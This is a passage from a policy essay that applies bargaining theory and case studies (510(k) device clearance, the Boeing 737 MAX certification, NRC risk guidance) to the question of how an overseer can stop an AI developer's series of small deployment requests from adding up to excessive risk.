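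A binding announcement helps the invented committee more, though less than it first appears, because the developer can choose its list knowing that the members will look ahead. It could announce (5, 0, 1) for the first meeting and (4, 4, 0) for the second. If the members refuse the first package, A and B will pass the second. A and C both prefer (5, 0, 1) to (4, 4, 0), so they approve the first package and then vote down the second. The total falls to 6, which is still twice what remains when the developer can adjust each proposal to the previous vote.

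Binding lists can also backfire. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues give an example in which their condition fails and the agenda-setter does worse when it is free to adapt. Voters know that it will make a more moderate proposal after a refusal, so they can safely refuse. A fixed list rules out that later proposal and makes a threat credible. A developer that has to follow a plan made in January may also be unable to use what it learns in April, even if it learns that M needs more safeguards.

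A workable compromise is for the oversight body to require a plan, let the developer depart from it if it gives reasons, and hold a final vote between the whole package and the starting position. On the invented committee, (0, 1, 2) would lose that vote unanimously, and the best outcome the developer could get is (4, 4, 0). This works only if the changes don't take effect before the final vote or are easy to undo, and if the developer can't start a new series right away.

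The overseer also needs a rule on what may go into a single request. Access and its safeguards should be in the same request. If the committee votes on access for forty partners in April and on the monitoring of those partners in May, it may approve the access and never get the monitoring. Unrelated benefits should be kept out, because Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding money or favours to any decision makes it manipulable under every voting rule that gives nobody a veto. The agenda-setter may not have to pay anything, since the ability to offer payments is enough to make each voter fear being the one left out.

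Suppose Congress required its own approval before a federal agency could use AI for certain purposes, such as choosing military targets or monitoring people at home. If the administration's allies could add approval for such a use to the annual defence budget, a legislator who objected would have to vote against soldiers' pay or a shipyard in their own district. A separate vote on each use would prevent that, but it would take up scarce congressional time and rule out some honest compromises, such as sceptics accepting a use in return for a well-funded inspector. A sensible rule would therefore let a bill combine a use with its own safeguards but nothing else.

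### Deadlines and silence

A closing date for a whole series of requests can strengthen the developer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show why with an example of four policies, treated here as deployment plans W, X, Y and Z, which the developer prefers in that order. In the example, Y is in force. Most members prefer W to X, X to Y and Y to Z, but most also prefer Y to W.

- If there is one vote left, the developer proposes X and wins.
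- If there are two votes left, it gets W. The members know that refusing at the first vote will bring them X at the second, and most prefer W to X.
- If there is no last vote, it gets nothing. The members see that X would soon lead to W, and since most of them prefer Y to W, they refuse to leave Y.

The developer thus does best with a few rounds and a known end. The last vote lets it make an offer that nobody can reopen, and when it can shift gains between members, three rounds' notice of the end is enough under simple majority rule. An agenda-setter may therefore invent a deadline or attach its proposal to somebody else's, such as the date by which Congress must raise the limit on government debt. If a developer tells its overseer that everything must be settled before a launch event in December, the overseer can reply that it will keep considering changes in January. The overseer must be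 willing to do so, but developers can fairly complain if no decision is ever final, and customers and investors also need to know what they can rely on.

A time limit on the review of a single request serves mainly to discipline the overseer, who could otherwise refuse by never answering and so avoid giving reasons. But the limit is dangerous if requests can expire before they are reviewed. Suppose the overseer can check one safety case a month and has thirty days for each request. If a developer files three on the same day, two will probably lapse. Two unchecked steps then take effect if silence counts as approval, and the developer may lose months over safe steps if it counts as refusal.

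The developer chooses when to file and how complete its evidence is, so the overseer deserves the benefit of the doubt more than the developer does. If the overseer has not decided by the deadline, the fallback should stay in force. To keep the overseer from using this as an excuse for delay, the rules can start the clock only when the safety case is complete, add time when several requests arrive together, and send any request that lapses to a second body that must decide it and publish its reasons.

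In a law requiring congressional approval of government AI uses, the rule for what happens when Congress does not act could matter more than any other part. Inaction blocks a use that needs an authorising act but permits one that may start unless Congress objects. An objection with the force of law would also go to the president, who could veto it on the agency's behalf, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Requiring an authorising act will sometimes hold up a useful and harmless system because Congress is busy or divided, so the list of uses that need approval should be short.

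### Asking again after a refusal

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner use a simple example to show how a developer can learn from refusals. A single overseer's ideal level of deployment is either 0.4 or 0.7, and the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that it is 0.7. The developer wants as much deployment as possible, up to 1, and a refusal leaves deployment at 0.

A proposer that can make only one request should ask for 0.8. Both kinds of overseer would accept that, since 0.8 is no further from 0.4 than 0 is. A request for 1 would succeed only with the more permissive overseer, so it would be worth 0.75 on average.

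Asking for 1 and coming down to 0.8 after a refusal fails if the overseer expects the lower request. An overseer with an ideal of 0.7 would much rather have 0.8 than 1, so it refuses and waits. Sellers of durable goods have the same problem, because they can't keep a price high if customers expect a sale. Economists call the general idea the Coase conjecture. If both sides are patient, no series of falling requests gets the developer more than about 0.8 in this example.

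The developer does better by first asking for slightly less than 0.4. The cautious overseer approves, because that is almost what it wants. The permissive overseer refuses, because it is about equally happy with 0.4 now and 1 a little later. After a refusal, the developer knows that it faces the permissive overseer and asks for 1. It has no reason to lower this request later, because the cautious overseer would already have approved. The average result is 25% of 0.4 plus 75% of 1, or 0.85. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging. It works because an overseer can find a deployment too small as well as too large, whereas a buyer never finds a price too low.

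In this model the game ends with the first approval. A developer that has won 0.4 can't return for more, so the model describes resubmission after a refusal, not a series of approvals that build on each other. If the developer could return, a permissive overseer might accept 0.4 and keep bargaining from there, and the developer could no longer infer from the approval which kind of overseer it faced.

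The right to ask again doesn't always help the developer, either. When the overseer's ideal can lie anywhere in a range, there may be a second equilibrium in which the developer starts high and comes down quickly, and the overseer ends up with roughly its own ideal. Suppose the ideal lies between 0 and 1, with likelihood proportional to its value, so 0.8 is twice as likely as 0.4. If the developer can ask only once, a request for 1 succeeds three times in four and gets it 0.75 on average. In the second equilibrium it gets the average ideal, about 0.67. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, and Ali, Kartik and Kleiner interpret these expectations as norms. An overseer with a reputation for waiting out high requests may therefore have less to fear from resubmission than one that usually gives in.

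A complete ban on resubmission would be too blunt. In the two-type example, it leaves the cautious overseer at 0.8, whereas leapfrogging would have given it almost exactly the 0.4 it wanted. A ban would also punish a developer that responded to a refusal by finding and repairing a fault in its system, and a developer could evade it by giving the model a new version number. But unlimited attempts let the developer search for the overseer's limit and give a weak safety case more chances to get through by luck.

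A waiting period is more precise. If each round of waiting reduces the value to both sides by some share, leapfrogging in the example is worth 0.85 times what is left, which is 0.84 after a 1% loss and 0.77 after a 10% loss. Once the loss exceeds about 6%, the developer does better by asking for 0.8 straight away. The overseer can waive the wait when the developer brings new evidence or a real change to the system, so that the delay mostly affects developers who resubmit the same case with a different number.

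An overseer also has to decide whether to publish its limit. The two-type example gives these results, rounded and for patient players:

| Arrangement | Result if the ideal is 0.4 | Result if the ideal is 0.7 | Developer's average | Overseer's average distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request, ideal private | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Repeated requests with leapfrogging | 0.4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
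| Developer knows the ideal | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Overseer binds itself to its ideal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0 |

If the overseer only reveals what it would accept, the developer asks for exactly that, and the overseer does worse than in any other row. It does best if it can announce its ideal as a ceiling and keep to it. But it would then have to refuse 0.75 when the alternative is nothing, even though it would prefer 0.75. A law, or a rule that only another body can change, can make such a refusal believable.

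Published limits have advantages not shown in this table. Developers can plan for them, rivals can check that everyone gets the same treatment, and outsiders can object if a limit is too lax. An overseer can keep private how far it would go in a particular case and still get most of these advantages by publishing binding ceilings, the evidence it requires, and the reasons for its past decisions.

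### Counter-proposals

In all these examples the overseer can say only yes or no, so an overseer whose ideal is 0.3 can end up at 0.6. If the overseer can make a final counter-offer, it offers 0.3, and the developer accepts because 0.3 is better than nothing. This works only if the counter-offer is final, because a developer that may reply with a last request can ask for 0.6 again.

*Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (Nunnari, 2018) examines how much a veto benefits its holder when each decision stays in force until a new proposal passes. Three players repeatedly divide a fixed sum, and a proposal passes if the veto player and at least one other support it. If the veto player has some chance to make proposals, the division moves over time towards giving that player everything, whatever the initial division. If the veto player can never propose, theory predicts that its share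 stays at its initial level.

Nunnari tested part of this in a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, with 96 students in eight sessions. They formed committees of three, each with one veto player, and divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in every round. The computer drew the first division at random. In each round, every member wrote a proposal, the computer picked one, and the committee voted between it and the current division. A die roll then determined whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 50% in half of the sessions and 75% in the other half, where players had more reason to think about the future.

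The veto players' average share rose over time, but more slowly in the sessions where the future counted for more. Once a veto player had at least 40 of the 60 tokens, the next division also gave them at least 40 in 98% of cases in the long games and 97% in the short ones. Divisions that gave the veto player at least 40 tokens made up 36% of all outcomes in the long games and 43% in the short ones. When veto players proposed a division, they asked on average for 8 more tokens than they already had in the long games and 13 more in the short ones, to be taken from whichever of the other two players had more.

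Under the theory, roughly equal divisions should have disappeared at once, but they survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in the long games and 55% in the short ones. Habits of fairness, or fear of what would follow, may lead people to keep a position they would abandon on pure calculation.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to AI oversight. The students were dividing money, not judging risks, and every veto player could also make proposals, so the experiment did not test an overseer that can only refuse. The prediction that such an overseer keeps what it has but gains nothing more comes from the theory alone. Still, theory and experiment both suggest that a veto becomes much stronger when its holder can sometimes put a proposal to the vote.

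That strength is also the main argument against giving an overseer full power to propose. The overseer could use the power to demand things unrelated to safety, as the veto players in the laboratory used it to enrich themselves. An overseer that designs a deployment also becomes partly responsible for it, and may be slow to admit that it was a mistake. And it needs staff who understand the system well enough to design a version that works.

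The rules can reduce these risks by limiting counter-proposals to narrower versions of what the developer requested, with fewer users, a shorter period or more monitoring. In response to M's request for general release in July, the overseer could then offer access for another hundred firms for six months, and the developer could accept or stay with its current forty.

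## Fixing the comparison point and a limit for the whole series

An overseer can have sound rules on who may propose what and still approve far too much if it compares each request with the last version it approved.

Suppose M starts with a 0.1% chance per year of serious misuse, such as an attack in which its help was decisive. The overseer may approve any new version that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of the last approved one, and the developer uses the whole allowance every time. The risk is 0.2% after one approval and 2.1% after twenty, which is 21 times the original risk, even though every request met the rule.

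The comparison point is the version the overseer measures a request's added risk against. Here it moves up with every approval, so the total risk can keep growing. A total risk limit prevents this by capping the risk the overseer will accept from all approved steps together. With a limit of 0.5%, the developer gets four approvals and must then lower the risk before adding more.

| Rule for each new version | Highest risk after 4 approvals | After 20 | After 50 |
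|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 points above the last version | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| At most a tenth more risk than the last version | 0.15% | 0.67% | 11.7% |
| At most 0.1 points above the original version | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| At most 0.1 points above the last version, and 0.5% in total | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The rule that allows a tenth more each time looks the strictest at first but ends up the loosest. Comparing every step with the original is the safest, but once the developer has used its 0.1 points, it can't add any more risk, however useful the next step would be. A total limit leaves more room for choice.

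The earlier argument that a series can't win more than a single request assumed that the overseer approves only steps that leave it no worse off. If it tolerates a small loss *t* each time, an approval guarantees only that *V*(*x*ₖ₊₁) ≥ *V*(*x*ₖ) − *t*. After *n* approvals, the guarantee is only *V*(*x*ₙ) ≥ *V*(*x*₀) − *nt*, which is very weak when *n* is large.

Some tolerance is reasonable, because new versions usually bring benefits that justify a little extra risk. If the benefits of each of the twenty steps justified adding 0.1 points, a risk of 2.1% may even be acceptable for all of them together, but the rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether it is.

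Small steps are also very hard to detect in tests. Suppose hired attackers get past M's safeguards in 1.0% of attempts, and each new version adds 0.1 percentage points. Testers would need about 163,000 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of telling 1.1% from 1.0% at the usual 5% significance level. After twenty versions the rate is 3.0%, and detecting the difference from the original with the same reliability takes fewer than 800 attempts on each. An overseer that compares each version only with the previous one could find "no significant difference" twenty times in a row while the attackers' success rate triples.

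The developer should therefore keep the original version working throughout the series, so that testers can run the same tests on both versions. Old results aren't enough, because attackers learn new techniques, so the tests in December may be much harder than those in January.

The limit should block only steps that add risk. If M's risk has gradually risen to 0.8% and the developer offers M2 at 0.6%, refusing M2 would leave the more dangerous model in use, so the overseer shouldn't refuse it merely because it exceeds the 0.5% limit.

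A limit on yearly risk also doesn't cap the risk over a longer period. The chance of at least one serious misuse in ten years is about 5% if the yearly risk is 0.5%, and about 19% if it is 2.1%.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

American medical-device law has allowed this kind of drift for decades. In 1976 Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk. It intended the riskiest, class III, to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Moderate-risk devices had an easier route, known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have come through the same route, and so may its own predicate, back to devices sold before 1976.

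Class III devices could use the easier route for a transitional period. In 1990 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set a schedule for ending that period, but in December 2012 the route was still open to 19 types of class III device, including the metal-on-metal hip implant.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced DePuy's ASR XL implant through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery among patients who had received it. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, giving "declining demand" as a reason. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat surgery at about 13% within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements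 combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide the same year.

Part of the problem was that DePuy could cite different predicates for different features, which specialists call a split predicate. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

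The chain ended with three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using them long before 2008 because they needed replacing much more often than other hips. A fixed comparison point would not have protected DePuy's patients, because an implant as safe as the originals would still have been a bad one. The overseer also needs to know that the first version in the series was acceptable.

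*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* gives a better idea of how common such ancestries are than one notorious implant can. It examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors spread over about seven generations, and one had 165. A long ancestry means that the last real test of safety may be many steps back, though it isn't evidence of harm.

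Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for the drift using product codes, by which the FDA groups devices with the same use and technology. This takes less work than comparing the technical details of every ancestor, for which the data are often missing. The da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, had 50 distinct devices in its ancestry under 15 codes, including an operating table and a surgical gauze. A new code in the chain suggests that a supposedly small change altered what the device does. An overseer of AI could use the same kind of alarm, for instance whenever M gains a new type of tool or user, though the alarm wouldn't measure how much risk the change had added.

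*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), by an Institute of Medicine committee convened at the FDA's request, concluded that the 510(k) route can't become a real safety evaluation as long as the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended replacing the route. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, the FDA had found 99.5% of devices with new technological features substantially equivalent. But the committee didn't believe there was a public-health crisis. It thought the data were too poor to show whether the cleared devices were safe or unsafe, and it was somewhat reassured by the long use of the older ones.

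The FDA kept the route. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, answered that the process needed "some fine-tuning" (RAPS, 2011). According to Medtech Insight's *510(k) Report*, the agency rejected outright only one of the 55 recommendations in its own review, a proposal to end split predicates. MedTech Dive recounts that the agency talked about retiring old predicates in 2018, dropped the idea after reading public comments, and later drafted advice on choosing good ones. An FDA agenda lists that advice as "under construction".

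Requiring premarket approval for every device wouldn't solve the problem either. Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip implant, told UCSF (2013) that even this stricter process doesn't always involve randomised trials.

### Flight-control software that outgrew its safety assessment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was the fourth generation and flew under an amended version of the same certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and the parts those changes affect, meet the safety standards, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest.

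Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The FAA then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It also found that the process worked for separate changes but "did not adequately address cumulative effects" or how systems interact with each other and the crew.

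The most important drift happened within the certification project itself. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it far more forceful. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing had told the FAA in its safety analysis that MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees, but that the finished version could move it 2.5 degrees at a time.

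Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing didn't repeat its safety assessments for the updated software. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which seemed manageable. The old limit would have stopped it at 0.6 degrees, after just over two seconds. The new limit was 2.5 degrees, and pilots who took more than nine seconds to react would face all of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second assumption, and several that showed pilots taking much longer.

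According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the description Boeing submitted to the FAA lacked full details of when MCAS would act and how hard it could push. Information about the software reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments. The review team thought the agency's engineers would probably have asked for further analysis if they had known the details, and that this analysis would probably have revealed the danger.

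In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee accused Boeing of downplaying MCAS's status as a "new system" to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, Good Morning America reported. Any rule that has lower requirements for small changes gives the applicant a motive to describe a change as small.

Drift alone doesn't explain the crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and how a faulty sensor activated it in both accidents, more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight. An updated assessment would have given Boeing and the FAA a good opportunity to question that design, but they might not have taken it.

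Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to make manufacturers seeking an amended certificate for an airliner assess how every significant design change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic crew reaction times. Manufacturers must update the assessment for each later significant change. They must also disclose systems that can act on safety-critical functions without a command from the crew. The act directed the FAA to work with other countries on a Changed Product Rule that considers the aircraft as a whole.

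These provisions deal well with outdated assessments. But the FAA still has to decide which changes are significant, so a long run of insignificant ones could go unnoticed unless somebody counts them. The review team had also recommended criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate. An AI overseer will need similar criteria to decide when a much-modified M has become a different system.

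### How the nuclear regulator counts small increases

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both the size of a change in risk and the total risk. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 (revised January 2018) applies when a reactor operator uses a risk calculation to support a request to change the terms of its licence. The main measure is core-damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of severe damage to the reactor core.

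| Change in core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | What the guide provides |
|---|---|
| A decrease | The change passes on this measure |
| An increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC considers it without a calculation of the total |
| An increase of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC doesn't normally consider it |

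The guide sets similar thresholds, each ten times lower, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

These numbers alone wouldn't stop drift, because an operator doesn't have to calculate the total for the smallest increases. Suppose a reactor starts at 5 in 100,000, and each change adds 0.9 in 1,000,000. Every change falls in the lowest category, but the fifty-sixth takes the reactor past 1 in 10,000.

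The guide relies on judgement to close this gap. NRC reviewers should consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in the plant's risk, and examine a request more closely as its result nears a threshold. If there are signs that the plant's total risk is considerably above 1 in 10,000, the operator should look for ways to reduce it. The NRC treats the thresholds as guidelines, so there is no automatic stop. The operator must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and monitor what happens after the change.

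An operator may also combine several changes in one request, so that reductions in risk offset increases. If any change adds risk, the operator has to quantify each change separately. The combination shouldn't make the most important kinds of accident more likely or turn a minor kind into an important one.

An AI overseer could adopt these conditions. If the developer adds a filter for biological questions but also gives M new hacking tools, the total risk may look unchanged while the risk of cyberattacks doubles. The developer could also hold back an easy safeguard in April to trade it for wider access in July, so the overseer shouldn't give credit for a safeguard that it would have required anyway.

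### Changes that need no new approval

Reactor operators make far too many changes for the NRC to approve each one. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which ones they can make on their own. In the form the NRC adopted in 1999, it contains eight tests, and a change that fails any of them needs a licence amendment. Among other things, the change may not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed, create the possibility of a different type of accident, or depart from the approved methods of analysis. The operator decides whether the tests apply, keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. (A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within eighteen months, so anyone who wants to copy the wording should check the current text.)

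The comparison point in this regulation moves because operators measure each change against the plant's updated safety analysis report, which includes earlier changes they made under the same rule. Operators can therefore make ten minimal increases in a row without needing approval for any of them.

The industry's guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, offers a partial solution. For the radiation dose from an accident, an increase counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining distance to the regulatory limit. The resulting dose must also stay below a stricter guideline that NRC reviewers use. An operator who takes the full 10% every time never reaches the regulatory limit, but has used about 65% of the original distance after ten changes and 88% after twenty.

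If M starts with a risk of 0.1% and the limit is 0.5%, this would allow the first change to add 0.04 percentage points of risk, and each one after it to add less. After twenty changes, the risk would be about 0.45%. The developer could keep improving M without a sudden stop, though it would have an incentive to make its largest change first.

The FDA has a different method for software. Since 2022, American law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new filing. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. That assessment should also cover the combined effect of all the changes.

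Suppose a hospital program finds 92% of the strokes in a set of brain scans. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new machines and release the result only if it still finds at least 92%. The standard stays at 92% however many updates follow. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could take the program down to 82%. The plan should also limit how often the manufacturer can try, since a slightly worse program will eventually pass by luck.

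The law also prevents drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer that wants to use such a device as a predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with a version later changed under the plan.

A change control plan combines a series of requests into one, so the overseer can judge them all before any change takes effect. It works best when the product has a narrow purpose and the tests cover nearly everything that matters. But M has thousands of uses. An overseer could sensibly approve a plan for faster responses or better translation, subject to fixed safety tests, but approving a plan for "general improvements" would amount to approving M2 in advance.

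### What triggers a new filing for an AI model

The AI rules in force at the end of 2026 specify when a developer must write a new report, but not how much risk the developer may add over a series of versions.

Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a model report sets out a model's risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives three examples of such grounds: further training materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, and a serious incident occurs.

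This test is useful because the developer compares the current model with the argument in its report, so ten small changes may together require an update even if none of them would alone. However, it relies on the developer to notice when that happens.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

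- The model's capabilities "have not materially changed since the last update".
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the code.

The words "since the last update" mean that small changes add up, because the last update stays the comparison point until there is a new one. Suppose a change of 0.3 points is material and M gains 0.1 points every two months. No single step is material, but the total is after six months. After the new report, the count starts again from the higher level. Drift can therefore still happen, in larger and better documented steps, unless each new assessment applies an absolute standard of acceptable risk.

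The "similarly safe or safer" exception resembles the 510(k) route, but the code requires the reference model to have gone through its own full risk assessment, so a model that was exempted for being similar can't serve as the reference for the next. The code also accepts reference models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025, which are in much the same position as the pre-1976 hips. However, a developer may not use one of these if it has other reasons to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

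California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified," but large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies. OpenAI uses the same framework for California and the EU, but ties its detailed update triggers to models covered by the EU act. It gives no numerical threshold for a substantial modification.

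| Rule | Trigger for a new report | Comparison point | Adds up past changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, main test | The justification for accepting the risk no longer holds | The justification in the current report | Only if the developer checks for it |
| OpenAI's six-monthly decision | A material change in capabilities, with exceptions | The last update | Up to the next update, then from zero |
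| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Left to the developer | Not required |

Both laws add up computing power. The EU counts the total used to train a model when deciding whether the strictest duties apply, and California includes later fine-tuning in its threshold, so twenty rounds of further training can bring a model under the rules. But none of these provisions adds up the increases in risk from one approved version to the next, or sets a point at which the developer must stop.

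It would help a good deal if each report stated how the model differs from the version in the first report as well as from the one in the previous report, with results for both comparisons from the same tests. The developer would have to pay to keep the first version available, but an overseer would no longer have to work out afterwards how the model had changed over the series.

### When nobody can put a number on the risk

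The obvious objection to a total risk limit is that nobody knows M's yearly chance of serious misuse to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why drug regulators can estimate risk more easily. Regulators usually know what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and have established methods for measuring how often it does. Developers test drugs on enough people for many of the harms to show up. With frontier AI, the kinds of harm may be unknown, and it is hard even to say where the regulated product begins and ends.

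The objection is partly right, but it applies at least as much to step-by-step limits. Suppose the developer's estimates are all one third of the true risk. Under the 0.5% limit, the true risk ends at 1.5%, which is bad. Under the rule that allows 0.1 points above the last version, it reaches 6.3% after twenty approvals and keeps rising. A total limit can be useful even with poor estimates, as long as the error is about the same for every version.

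This approach fails when the developer can choose its estimates to fit. If M has 0.05 points left under the limit and the next step would add 0.2, the developer will be strongly tempted to find assumptions that bring the estimate down to 0.05. An overseer that can't check those assumptions shouldn't put much trust in the total.

The overseer can instead use ordinal limits, which rank levels of danger without saying how far apart they are. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. For example, a model is in the second tier for weapons if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The overseer could make such a tier a capability ceiling, which no version of M may reach without a separate decision at the highest level. A developer can't avoid this ceiling by making twenty small improvements,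 because the overseer compares every version with the same description.

This works only if the description keeps the same meaning. OpenAI measures that second weapons tier against the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed comparison point. But in its lowest tier for cyberattacks, a model may offer help "equivalent to publicly available resources". As public models improve, that phrase covers increasingly dangerous help, even if the wording stays the same.

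The overseer also needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, and that it regards a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. This approach is right for a ceiling. Weak tests can then block a harmless model, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better ones.

Ordinal limits can't be added up, so the labels can't be used to calculate whether three "low" risks together make a low risk or a high one. A model can also become much more dangerous within a tier without crossing the limit. Tiers don't account for how a model is used, either. If M stays in the same tier while its users grow from 2,000 employees to 2 million customers, a thousand times as many people might misuse it. Separate tiers also don't show the effect of combining moderate hacking skill with a moderate ability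 to avoid detection in one system.

A developer's own tiers may not be ceilings. Under OpenAI's framework, a model whose remaining risk is too high can still go ahead if the company adds safeguards that it judges sufficient. OpenAI can also change the tiers. Its board committee sees material changes, and the company publishes them within 30 days after they take effect. An overseer that relies on a ceiling should treat any proposal to raise it as a separate request and compare the new ceiling with the original.

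The overseer can cover some of what tiers miss by setting limits on things anyone can count. M's approval might allow up to 100 firms, no new tools, and at most five updates or 10% more training before a complete reassessment. Such limits account for accumulated changes without requiring an estimate of risk. They are crude, since one update can do more harm than five others. A developer may also pack more into each update to use fewer updates, so the limits have to cover the amount of further training as well as the number of updates. The count must also continue when the developer renames the model, because M2 takes over M's users and most of what M learned.

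## Choosing the size, order and spacing of the steps

A total risk limit determines how far a series may go, but not how many steps the developer should take or how long the overseer should wait between them. Each step takes time, so even a safe system reaches its users later. The benefit is that a small deployment can reveal a fault while it affects few people and the developer can still switch the system off.

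Suppose general release of M would bring $100 million a year in benefits if M is sound, and cost $1 billion a year if it has a serious fault. The overseer puts the chance of a serious fault at 20%. A pilot would give 1% of users access for a year, and the overseer would open M to everyone in the second year only if the pilot showed that M was sound.

| Choice | Expected result over two years |
|---|---|
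| Refuse | $0 |
| Release to everyone, withdraw after a year if M is faulty | Loss of $40 million |
| Pilot that always reveals a fault | Gain of $78.8 million |
| Pilot that gives an answer only half the time, with refusal otherwise | Gain of $38.8 million |
| Pilot whose harm nobody can confine or undo | Loss of $319.2 million |

A full release reveals the fault as well as the pilot does, but does a hundred times the damage. The pilot loses its advantage if a fault does its full damage however few people use M, and continues after the developer withdraws access. That could happen if somebody published M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks spread irreversibly once weights are public and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Publishing weights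 therefore can't serve as a pilot, even if only forty people download them on the first day.

### Economic models of staged release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, preprint) models a developer who can sell a new AI system to everyone straight away or try it on a limited group first. The system can harm people who never bought it, in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, and the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. A trial produces information with probability (*users*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which it is certain to do so. The smaller α is, the more likely a small trial is to produce information.

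If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a pilot with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of giving an answer, and one with 250,000 users has a 50% chance. If α is 0.1 instead, the chance with 10,000 users is 63%. An overseer therefore needs some idea of how hard a fault is to find before choosing the size of a pilot.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer left to itself doesn't choose the best amount of testing for society, because it doesn't bear all the harm to other people. A tax on the harm wouldn't correct this. If the overseer expects $30 million of harm and the developer expects $3 million, the developer will expect to pay only $3 million under a tax equal to the actual harm. The overseer could multiply the tax by ten, but it would have to know the developer's private estimate.

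They propose approval in two stages. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. It can make both decisions using its own estimate of the harm, without the developer's. This works in the model because everybody sees the trial results, but in practice the developer usually runs the trial and keeps the logs. The model also leaves out the fixed cost of a trial, which would make some systems not worth testing.

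Whether evidence comes from use or simply with time also matters. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two earlier models. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), society learns about the risk of a disaster as time passes, whatever the level of adoption, which is a reason to delay. In Gans (2024), society learns by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption as long as adoption is reversible.

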